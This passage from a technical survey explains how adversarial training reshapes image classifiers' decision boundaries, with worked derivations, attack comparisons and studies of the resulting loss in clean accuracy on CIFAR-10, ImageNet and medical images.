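Paiton and colleagues also recorded which class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions. In the 50-layer network, adversarial training made these neighbouring classes more varied for eight of the ten original classes. The entropy of the labels is higher when the directions lead to many classes in similar proportions. Averaged over the ten classes, it rose from 1.52 to 1.70. It rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships.

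The evidence for this effect is weaker than for distance and curvature. In the wide network, variety increased for only six classes, and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. For cats, variety rose in one architecture and fell in the other. With ten images per class, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Flatness alone might also produce some of the extra variety, because of how the search method works. If the boundary with one class were perfectly flat, the shortest path to it would be perpendicular to it. Every later direction is at right angles to that path, so it would run parallel to the boundary and have to lead to a different class. Paiton and colleagues instead interpret the greater variety as a sign that the nearest classes are less closely related in meaning to the original one.

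The study covers small images and older networks. The CIFAR-10 networks date from 2019 and 2020, and Paiton and colleagues used only one training run of each. They trained MNIST networks from five random starts and found little variation between runs. Adversarial training also increased distances on MNIST, but MNIST pixels are mostly at the ends of their range, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. This method has not yet been used to test whether the same geometry holds for large photographs.

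### Simple attacks become nearly as effective as complex ones

A flatter boundary and a more linear loss make the attacker's search easier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning, with a budget of 4/255. DeepFool, which they also used to generate training examples, repeatedly approximates the network's scores as linear and moves the input to where the boundary would be under that approximation.

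| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| 7-step PGD | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20-step PGD | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before fine-tuning, twenty-step PGD lowered accuracy by almost 38 points more than FGSM did. Afterwards the difference was about four points. The fine-tuned network was much harder to fool, and the extra steps gave an attacker little advantage.

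Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, found the same on 1,000 ImageNet images with 50-layer networks. DeepFool needed a median of four steps to fool the ordinary network and two to fool the adversarially trained one, and the maximum fell from 15 steps to four. However, the perturbations for the adversarially trained network were about 17 times as long, with an average ℓ2 length of 3.6 compared with 0.2.

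They also tested attackers who see only the predicted label. These attackers must estimate the boundary's direction from many queries, which is easier if the boundary is flat. On the ordinary network, GeoDA, an attack that assumes a nearly flat boundary, found perturbations about as small as those found by HopSkipJump, a leading alternative. On the adversarially trained network, GeoDA's perturbations were much smaller than HopSkipJump's for the same number of queries.

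Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps less against these more realistic attackers, because it lengthened their perturbations by a factor of less than 17. The gain is smaller partly because an attacker with few queries also does badly against the ordinary network, which leaves less room for improvement. For any given number of queries, the adversarially trained network still required larger perturbations than the ordinary one.

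## Why the min-max objective smooths the boundary

Adversarially trained networks have flatter boundaries and more gradual scores than ordinary ones, even though the min-max objective contains no term for curvature. This seems to happen because the inner maximum acts like an added penalty. For a small perturbation budget, it is roughly a penalty on the size of the input gradient. For two classes and a loss that counts errors, it is exactly a penalty on the amount of data close to the decision boundary. This penalty usually favours a shorter and straighter boundary.

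### A penalty on the input gradient

FGSM treats the loss as linear near the image, so the worst ℓ∞ perturbation raises it by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient. For a general ℓp budget the rise is ε‖g‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Mathematicians call this the dual norm. It is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget, the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget and the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 budget. Putting the rise into the outer minimisation gives

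$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_q\,\big],$$

with an error of order ε². Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, describe the first term as orienting the decision boundary and the second as smoothing the classifier.

For equal ε, an ℓ∞ adversary smooths the boundary most, because it penalizes the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm that an ℓ2 adversary penalizes. But the usual budgets differ. If all 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 gradient g have the same size, the penalty is 1.74‖g‖₂ at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 0.5‖g‖₂ at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If only one component is nonzero, the ℓ∞ penalty drops to 0.03‖g‖₂ and the ℓ2 penalty stays the same.

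With cross-entropy, the penalty equals (ε/p)‖∇p‖_q, where p is the probability of the correct class. The same gradient norm therefore gives a penalty nine times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9.

The approximation gets worse as the budget grows. The approximation compares with the true inner maximum as follows in the earlier two-pixel example, where the loss rises by d₁ − d₁²/8 + d₂.

| Budget | Gradient penalty | True maximum rise |
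|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 16 | 10 |

The penalty is too high here because the loss curves downwards. It is too low where the loss curves upwards, and it is zero at any image where the gradient is zero, even if the loss rises steeply nearby. This fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against only at small budgets.

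*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2024) credits the gradient-penalty form to Finlay and Oberman. It notes that even a later, rigorous version for residual networks doesn't show that the two objectives have similar minimisers.

Like the penalty in CURE, the gradient penalty can fall without any change in the boundary. To isolate the boundary, we can use a loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. That loss has no useful gradient, so we have to calculate the adversary's effect another way.

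### A penalty on the length of the boundary

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, did this calculation for two classes. Their classifier can be any region A of the input space: it assigns class 1 inside A and class 0 outside. The adversarial risk is the robust error from the derivation of TRADES, the sum of natural error (here called ordinary risk) and boundary error. A boundary error occurs where the classifier is right but the other side of the boundary is less than ε away. Hence

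$$\text{adversarial risk}=\text{ordinary risk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big[P\big(y=0,\ x\notin A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big)+P\big(y=1,\ x\in A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big)\Big],$$

where Aᶜ is the region outside A. The identity is exact for every budget and every norm.

Bungert and colleagues call Per_ε a perimeter because it measures the data in a thin strip on either side of the boundary. In two dimensions, each strip has an area of about ε times the boundary's length, so dividing by ε leaves the length, weighted by the density of the data. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a unit square and points near the boundary are equally likely to have either label. With a budget of 0.01, a straight boundary across the square adds one percentage point to the risk. A zigzag with 45-degree teeth, much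 larger than the budget, is 1.41 times as long and adds about 1.4 points, because more data lie close enough for the adversary to push across it.

For an ℓ2 adversary with any perturbation budget, at least one optimal classifier provably has a boundary without corners. The boundary's direction changes continuously, although its curvature may be unbounded. This is true even if every optimal classifier for the ordinary problem, without an adversary, is irregular, and even if the data are a finite set of points.

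### The shortest of the equally accurate boundaries

As the budget shrinks, the ordinary risk dominates, and the penalty only matters when choosing between equally accurate classifiers. Suppose class 0 is on the left, class 1 is on the right, and both labels are equally likely throughout a band between them. Every boundary that runs from top to bottom within the band, straight or jagged, gives the same ordinary risk. Even with a tiny budget, the penalty is smallest for the boundary with the least data near it. This boundary is a straight line if the data in the band are evenly spread. Otherwise, it bends towards places where data are sparse.

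Bungert and Stinson proved more generally that, for continuous densities, the thickened perimeter tends to the length of the boundary (or its surface area in higher dimensions), weighted by the density of the data. The optimal robust classifiers then converge, at least along a subsequence, to a Bayes classifier whose boundary has the smallest weighted length. Their proof of convergence needs a regularity condition, which holds for continuous densities if that boundary is smooth enough.

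### How the boundary moves as the budget grows

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the budget as if it were time and asked how the optimal boundary moves as it increases from zero. Write ρ₀ and ρ₁ for the densities of the two classes, each scaled by its share of the data, and consider an ℓ2 adversary. Pushing a small patch of the boundary outwards, away from class 1, has two effects. It exposes the class 0 inputs at distance ε outside the patch, and it protects the class 1 inputs at distance ε inside. At the optimum these amounts are equal:

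$$\rho_1(x-\varepsilon\nu)\prod_i(1-\varepsilon\kappa_i)=\rho_0(x+\varepsilon\nu)\prod_i(1+\varepsilon\kappa_i).$$

Here ν is the outward direction and the κᵢ are the principal curvatures at x, positive where class 1 bulges outwards. The products account for the change in area, because a layer outside a bulge is larger than the patch and a layer inside it is smaller. If the densities are otherwise balanced, moving the boundary of a bulge inwards therefore lowers the risk, because it protects more of class 0 than it exposes of class 1.

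For small budgets, this condition gives the outward speed of the boundary per unit of budget:

$$v=-\frac{\nabla\rho\cdot\nu+\rho\sum_i\kappa_i}{(\nabla\rho_0-\nabla\rho_1)\cdot\nu},\qquad \rho=\rho_0+\rho_1.$$

(The published formula has the opposite sign in the denominator, which would make a disc grow, but the paper's own worked example has the correct sign.) The first term in the numerator moves the boundary towards sparser data. The second is a weighted form of mean curvature flow, in which a surface moves at a speed proportional to its curvature, so bulges shrink and dents fill in. The denominator slows the movement where the data changes quickly from one class to the other. García Trillos and Murray derived the same initial speed for a classifier that minimises ordinary risk plus ε times the weighted length of its boundary.

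Only the sum of the curvatures matters in this formula. At a saddle-shaped point with curvatures of +1 and −1, the two cancel. They also cancel in the full balance condition, since both products equal 1 − ε². The theory therefore predicts that adversarial training will tend to reduce the average curvature, which need not flatten the boundary in every direction.

In one dimension, García Trillos and Murray proved that their equations give the best classifier for small budgets. In higher dimensions, their proof assumes that the evolving boundary stays smooth, and they left open whether its curvature is bounded. In *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) proved a link between mean curvature flow and a modified form of adversarial training. This version starts from the Bayes classifier and repeatedly finds a new classifier with a short boundary,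 penalizing changes more the further they are from the previous boundary. Standard adversarial training instead solves a single problem at a fixed budget.

### A disc that shrinks

A disc shows the effect of curvature in numbers. Let the data be spread evenly over a disc of radius 1.5. Everything within 0.5 of the centre belongs to class 1, and from there the share of class 1 falls steadily to zero at the edge. At a distance r from the centre, between 0.5 and 1.5, the densities of class 1 and class 0 are then proportional to

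$$\rho_1(r)=3-2r,\qquad \rho_0(r)=2r-1.$$

They are equal at r = 1, so the Bayes classifier assigns class 1 inside the circle of radius 1.

Now add an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.1. If the boundary is a circle of radius R, the adversary can cause errors on class 0 inputs closer to the centre than R + ε and on class 1 inputs further out than R − ε. Increasing R slightly exposes a thin ring of class 0 and protects a thin ring of class 1. The amount of data in each ring is proportional to its radius times the density there, so the optimum satisfies

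$$(R+\varepsilon)\,\rho_0(R+\varepsilon)=(R-\varepsilon)\,\rho_1(R-\varepsilon).$$

At R = 1, the left side is 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 and the right side is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The two densities are the same, but the outer ring is longer, so shrinking the circle lowers the risk. Substituting the densities gives

$$R^2-R+\varepsilon^2+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=0,\qquad R=\frac{1+\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon-4\varepsilon^2}}{2}\approx 0.936.$$

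At this radius both sides equal 1.11. The speed formula gives v = −1/2 at the start, since the total density is constant at 2, the curvature is 1 and the denominator is 4. It predicts a radius of 0.95, close to the exact value. For a budget of 0.01, both methods give a radius of 0.995.

A straight boundary with the same densities stays where it is. If r now measures position along a line and the boundary is at b, the balance condition is 2(b + ε) − 1 = 3 − 2(b − ε). The ε terms cancel, leaving b = 1, so the disc's boundary moves only because it is curved.

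Shrinking the circle from 1 to 0.936 lowers the adversarial risk only slightly, from 32.0% to 31.7%, and raises the ordinary risk from 22.2% to 22.6%. At a larger budget of 0.28, assigning class 0 to every input has a lower adversarial risk than any circle, so the region for class 1 disappears.

### How far the boundary can move

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) puts a general limit on this movement. It allows a classifier to be any region, whereas Nakkiran had earlier derived a trade-off for simple classifiers.

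They measure the Hausdorff distance between the optimal robust region and the Bayes region, which is the largest distance from any point of one region to the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, and for budgets up to 1, they prove that

$$\text{distance}\le\begin{cases}C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the Bayes boundary is smooth,}\\ C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if it has corners.}\end{cases}$$

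The constants don't depend on ε. The theorem assumes that:

- both class densities are continuous, and near the Bayes boundary they change at a limited rate;
- some data can occur everywhere, so the total density is never zero;
- the gap between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, at points close to it;
- the Bayes boundary has at worst corners, with no cusps or fractal detail.

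The third assumption rules out a band where both labels are equally likely, since the Bayes boundary is not unique there. The disc satisfies this assumption because the gap between its densities is 4|r − 1|.

The argument for the smooth case is short if the robust boundary is smooth too. Suppose the point of the robust region furthest outside the Bayes region is at a distance D from it. Because no point is further out, the robust boundary there can't curve inward much more than the Bayes boundary does. For some constants C and c, the balance condition then implies that ρ₁/ρ₀ is at least 1 − Cε at that point, while the gap assumption implies that it is at most 1 − cD. Together these give D ≤ (C/c)ε. The full proof drops the assumption that the robust boundary is smooth, and shows that if the robust region stuck out further than the bound allows, removing a ball from the protruding part would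 lower the adversarial risk.

Corners move further than smooth parts of the boundary because cutting them off shortens the boundary a lot with little loss of accuracy. Cutting back a corner by a distance r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces adversarial risk by order εr. The removed area is of order r² and the gap between the densities there is of order r, so the ordinary risk rises by only about r³. These two effects balance when r is of order √ε. Morris and colleagues illustrate this by replacing a right-angled corner with a circular arc. With the constants from their example, the tip retreats by about 1.13√ε, which is 0.11 when ε is 0.01 and 0.011 when ε is 0.0001. They call this calculation heuristic because it replaces the thickened perimeter with the ordinary length. For smooth boundaries, a limit on the movement proportional to ε is the best possible,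 because the disc's boundary moves by about ε/2.

Whether a boundary counts as smooth depends on the adversary's norm. For an ℓ∞ adversary, a square with sides parallel to the axes counts as smooth despite its corners, but a disc does not, because the adversary's best direction is a vector of signs, which jumps at the four points where the circle is horizontal or vertical. In that case, the theorem guarantees only a distance of order √ε. The theorem does not cover problems with more than two classes, where corners may also matter because boundaries meet at junctions. Morris and colleagues hope that their result for corners will help with these problems.

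An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, making the budget a hundred times smaller would reduce that bound by only 0.15%, while the new bounds would shrink by a factor of 10 or 100. However, the constants in the new bounds still depend on the dimension, and C₁ is proportional to d if the other features of the problem stay fixed. A ball in 3,072 dimensions with the same densities as the disc would at first shrink about 1,500 times as fast as the budget grows, because the curvatures in all directions add up. So the theorem allows the boundary to move a lot at the budgets used for images.

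### How much data the theorem needs

The bounds above assume that the whole distribution is known. Morris and colleagues also prove them for a classifier that minimises the adversarial risk on n samples, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. This version adds the assumption that the data fill a bounded region and that both classes can occur everywhere in it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples must be at least

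$$n\gtrsim\varepsilon^{-3d/2}\ \text{ with corners},\qquad n\gtrsim\varepsilon^{-2d}\ \text{ for a smooth boundary}.$$

The exponent in the smooth case must be slightly larger than 2d. This case requires more samples because its guarantee is tighter. In two dimensions with a budget of 0.1, the formulas give 1,000 samples, or 10,000 in the smooth case. For CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they give about 10¹³⁸⁷, or 10¹⁸⁴⁹ in the smooth case, but the training set has only 50,000 images. Morris and colleagues attribute part of the requirement to their method of proof and hoped for about ε^(−d), which would still be about 10⁹²⁵ samples for CIFAR-10.

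*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also studies what classifiers of any shape can learn from samples. It splits the excess adversarial risk into the excess ordinary risk and a term for how susceptible the boundary is to attack, a split similar to the one in the perimeter identity. In the worst case, the adversary still adds some risk even when the distribution is known. Under some kinds of attack, a classifier whose ordinary risk falls as fast as possible with more data does not reduce its adversarial risk as fast as it could.

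### Smooth and complicated at once

The perimeter results seem to contradict Mądry and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that a robust boundary can be "significantly more complicated" than an ordinary one. To illustrate this, they drew points that a straight line separates, then drew an ℓ∞ box centred on each point. The line cuts through some of these boxes, and only a winding curve separates the boxes. They also cited their experiment in which small MNIST networks could learn from clean images but not from adversarial ones.

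A concrete version of the drawing shows that both accounts can be right. Place class 1 points at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, at a height of 0.05. Place class 0 points halfway between them, at a height of −0.05. The horizontal line at height zero classifies them all correctly, but an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.1 can push every point across it. Now take the wave

$$y=-0.07\cos(2\pi x)$$

as the boundary instead. It passes below the box around every class 1 point and above the box around every class 0 point, so the adversary can't cause any errors.

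Both boundaries have zero ordinary risk. The penalty ε·Per_ε is 1 for the line, because every point lies within ε of it, and 0 for the wave. The wave is about 5% longer, yet its thickened perimeter is smaller. The penalty measures how much data lies near the boundary, which is equivalent to measuring length only if the data points are closely spaced relative to ε. With a few scattered points, the min-max objective can be lower for the longer boundary, as it is in the drawing.

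The wave is also smooth, with a radius of curvature that is never below 0.36, more than three times the budget. But it has to bend once for every data point, so a thousand points require about a thousand bends. A small network might be unable to produce that many, even though the curvature is low at every point.

Bungert and colleagues give examples of such boundaries winding between balls around data points. In one, four points form a square, with opposite corners in the same class and the balls around neighbouring points just touching. A classifier has zero adversarial risk whenever it labels all four balls correctly. The smallest optimal region for class 1 is the two balls around its own points, and the largest is everything except the two balls of class 0. Many regions in between are also optimal, including some with jagged boundaries, because irregularities outside the balls don't increase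 the adversarial risk. The objective therefore allows a smooth boundary in empty parts of the input space but doesn't require one.

More data can remove the bends. If the points come from two overlapping classes whose Bayes boundary is a straight line, boxes from opposite classes begin to overlap as the sample grows, and no curve can separate them all. The theorem of Morris and colleagues shows that, with enough samples, the best robust boundary is again near the line. Image datasets are far smaller than the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't rule out a winding boundary for them.

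Trained networks also differ from the classifiers in these theorems, which can have any shape and minimise the adversarial risk exactly. A network can represent only some boundaries, and training uses an approximate search to lower a substitute loss. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends the small-budget result to neural networks. In the limit, training still selects a Bayes classifier, but one that minimises the sum of the output's steepness, weighted by the density of the data, and the Barron norm, which the proof uses to control the network's weights. Training may therefore select a boundary that is longer than the shortest one but that the network can represent with smaller weights.

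The MNIST experiment is only indirect evidence of a complicated boundary, because Mądry and colleagues measured the networks' loss and accuracy, not the shape of their boundaries. The larger networks may have used their extra capacity for something else, such as keeping the scores steady within each box. Paiton and colleagues measured boundaries directly and found that they were flatter after adversarial training, which agrees with the perimeter theory. But they measured curvature at individual points, and a boundary that is nearly flat at each of those points could still bend many times between distant images.

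## The cost in clean accuracy and its explanations

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by several percentage points. Some researchers think this drop is unavoidable, because part of a network's accuracy comes from patterns that an adversary can easily destroy. Others think a classifier could be both robust and fully accurate, and that training fails to find one because there is too little data or the classifiers are too simple.

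### Measuring the cost

Researchers measure the loss in clean accuracy by comparing two networks with the same architecture, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial examples. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made this comparison in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), using CIFAR-10, a narrow residual network and several ℓ∞ perturbation budgets.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget | Cost in points |
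|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 2.6 |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 5.7 |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 12.6 |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more at larger budgets, and at small budgets it may not lower it at all. On MNIST, training with a budget of 0.1 gave 99.4% clean accuracy, about the same as ordinary training, while a budget of 0.3 gave 97.4%. Tsipras and colleagues also tried batches in which half the images were clean. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. Clean accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than with ordinary training, so leaving clean images out of training doesn't fully explain the drop.

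Papers on robust training rarely report the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training. For *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Niklas Bunzel looked up published accuracies for ordinarily trained networks with the same architectures as 186 models on RobustBench. The last three columns give the average number of points by which the robust models fall short of the ordinary ones.

| Test | Models | Exact matches | Gap, exact matches | Gap, including proxies | Gap to the best ordinary model |
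|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 41 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 10 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

(Several of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. These numbers come from the tables.)

The gap to the best ordinary model reflects both the accuracy lost in gaining robustness and differences in architecture, so comparisons with an ordinary model of the same architecture are more informative. For 94 models, Bunzel found no exact match and used a related architecture with a known accuracy as a proxy. The proxy for the very large WideResNet-70-16 is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8.

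The proxy accuracies for CIFAR-100 seem to be wrong. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.1%, which the paper reports as 20.2 points below its proxy. This implies a proxy accuracy of 95.3%, which is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. A comparable network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.8% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point difference from exact matches is therefore the better estimate, although it comes from only ten models.

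Even the exact matches may understate the cost. About a quarter of the robust models in the two ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR images used extra training data, while most of their ordinary counterparts did not. On ImageNet, Bunzel used the ordinary models' accuracies from the original training recipes, although better recipes now exist. The averages include no robust models newer than 2024.

The gap also varies widely around these averages, from 2.2 to 15.8 points among the exact matches on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The ten most robust models in that test average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98, so a more robust model isn't necessarily less accurate on clean data.

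### A problem in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y with 95% probability and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

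The average of the 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by −0.06y. The average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign is correct only 0.13% of the time. The adversary can't change the sign of the strong feature with the same budget.

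Every classifier faces a limit, however it combines the two kinds of feature. After the shift, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct strong feature therefore looks like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so it gets the first right only as often as it gets the second wrong.

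Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is correct, and e₂ its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then

$$\text{clean error}=0.95\,e_1+0.05\,e_2,\qquad \text{robust accuracy}\le 0.95\,e_2+0.05\,e_1 .$$

If the clean error is at most 1%, e₂ can be at most 0.2, and robust accuracy can be at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which is exactly at this limit. Its clean accuracy is 4.9 points lower than that of a classifier that averages the weak features.

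Neither more data nor a larger network can remove this drop in clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a type of linear classifier and when the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training relies on those features and yields less than 1% robust accuracy. In the same setting, adversarial training gives them zero weight and reaches 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

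A linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 5 and 7 behaves similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Tsipras and colleagues then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. The resulting classifier was robust, and adding less correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

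It is unclear whether photographs resemble the constructed problem. The limit applies only when the budget is at least twice the mean of a weak feature. At a budget of 0.01, averaging the weak features still gives 97.7% robust accuracy. The problem also needs a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejects this explanation for images because people seem to classify them both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore.

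### Useful but fragile features

If networks do use such patterns, it should be possible to separate them from the visible content of an image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, began with a definition. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

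$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

In the constructed problem, a budget of 0.06 lowers the strong feature's correlation from 0.90 to 0.84. It lowers a weak feature's correlation from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak feature is useful but fragile.

Ilyas and colleagues then built a training set in which only fragile features could predict the labels. They chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images nevertheless classified ordinary test images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target classes.

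In a second experiment, they removed the fragile features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and changed its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a considerably robust network. When they used an ordinary network to guide the changes, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

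According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several initially sceptical groups replicated and extended these findings. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features don't explain every adversarial example, since Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are truly useful, and proposes counting a feature as such only if it helps under several ways of learning from the data.

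Medical images provide a more direct test of what fragile features contribute. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small images, with a budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on the fragile features reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. (All accuracies are averages over classes, so common classes don't dominate.)

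They also trained networks with TRADES, which discourages the use of fragile features. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points, depending on the dataset. They then tested the networks on images degraded by blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions.

| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue (PathMNIST) | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue (PathMNIST) | TRADES | 76.1% | 45.8% |
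| Retina (OctMNIST) | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retina (OctMNIST) | TRADES | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The adversarially trained networks did better on corrupted images in four of the five datasets, but not on the chest X-rays. Some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training would therefore also be lost if image quality changed slightly. A hospital with a different scanner might prefer the network with the lower clean accuracy. However, Mouton and colleagues didn't train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which could have narrowed the difference, and they didn't test images from other hospitals.

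The fragile-feature explanation accounts for what a robust network has to do without, but it doesn't establish whether the network could make up the lost accuracy by using robust features better.

### A cost that unlimited data does not remove

In one family of problems, it provably can't. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The network reads a few labelled examples of a new task and an unlabelled input, then predicts the missing label without changing its weights. It is trained on many such tasks, and during adversarial training the adversary perturbs only the unlabelled input, within an ℓ2 budget.

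In each task, the inputs form two Gaussian clusters with means μ and −μ and a common covariance matrix Σ, all rotated at random. Kumano proved that a deep enough network of this type, adversarially trained on enough tasks, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible robust error on new tasks, given enough labelled examples. But its clean accuracy can be lower than that of an ordinarily trained network, even with infinitely many tasks and examples.

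The reason is that the best clean classifier and the best robust one weight the features differently. Leaving out the rotation, the weights are

$$w_{\text{clean}}=\Sigma^{-1}\mu,\qquad w_{\text{robust}}=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

where τ grows with the budget ε and satisfies τ‖w_robust‖₂ = ε. The clean classifier divides each feature's mean by its variance, so a feature with a small mean can have a large weight if it also has little noise. Adding τ to every variance reduces that advantage.

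Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Used alone, the second is more accurate, at 99.87% compared with 97.7% for the first. For τ = 1, which corresponds to a budget of 1.04, the classifiers compare as follows.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean | (2, 30) | 99.98% | almost 0% |
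| Best robust | (1, 0.30) | 98.2% | 84.1% |

The second feature is useful but fragile, because the adversary can easily move it by more than 0.3. The robust classifier gives it little weight and loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy. If the two features had the same variance, both classifiers would weight them in the same proportion, and the robust classifier would lose no clean accuracy.

Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These networks trained on limited data, so the effect described by the theorem may not be the only reason for any loss of clean accuracy.

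### Separated classes

In both theoretical examples, the classes overlap. To find out whether classes also overlap in real image datasets, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class.

| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
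| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They first removed a handful of duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. In all four datasets, images from different classes were then further apart than twice the budget.

If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. Such a perturbation leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent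 in these tasks.

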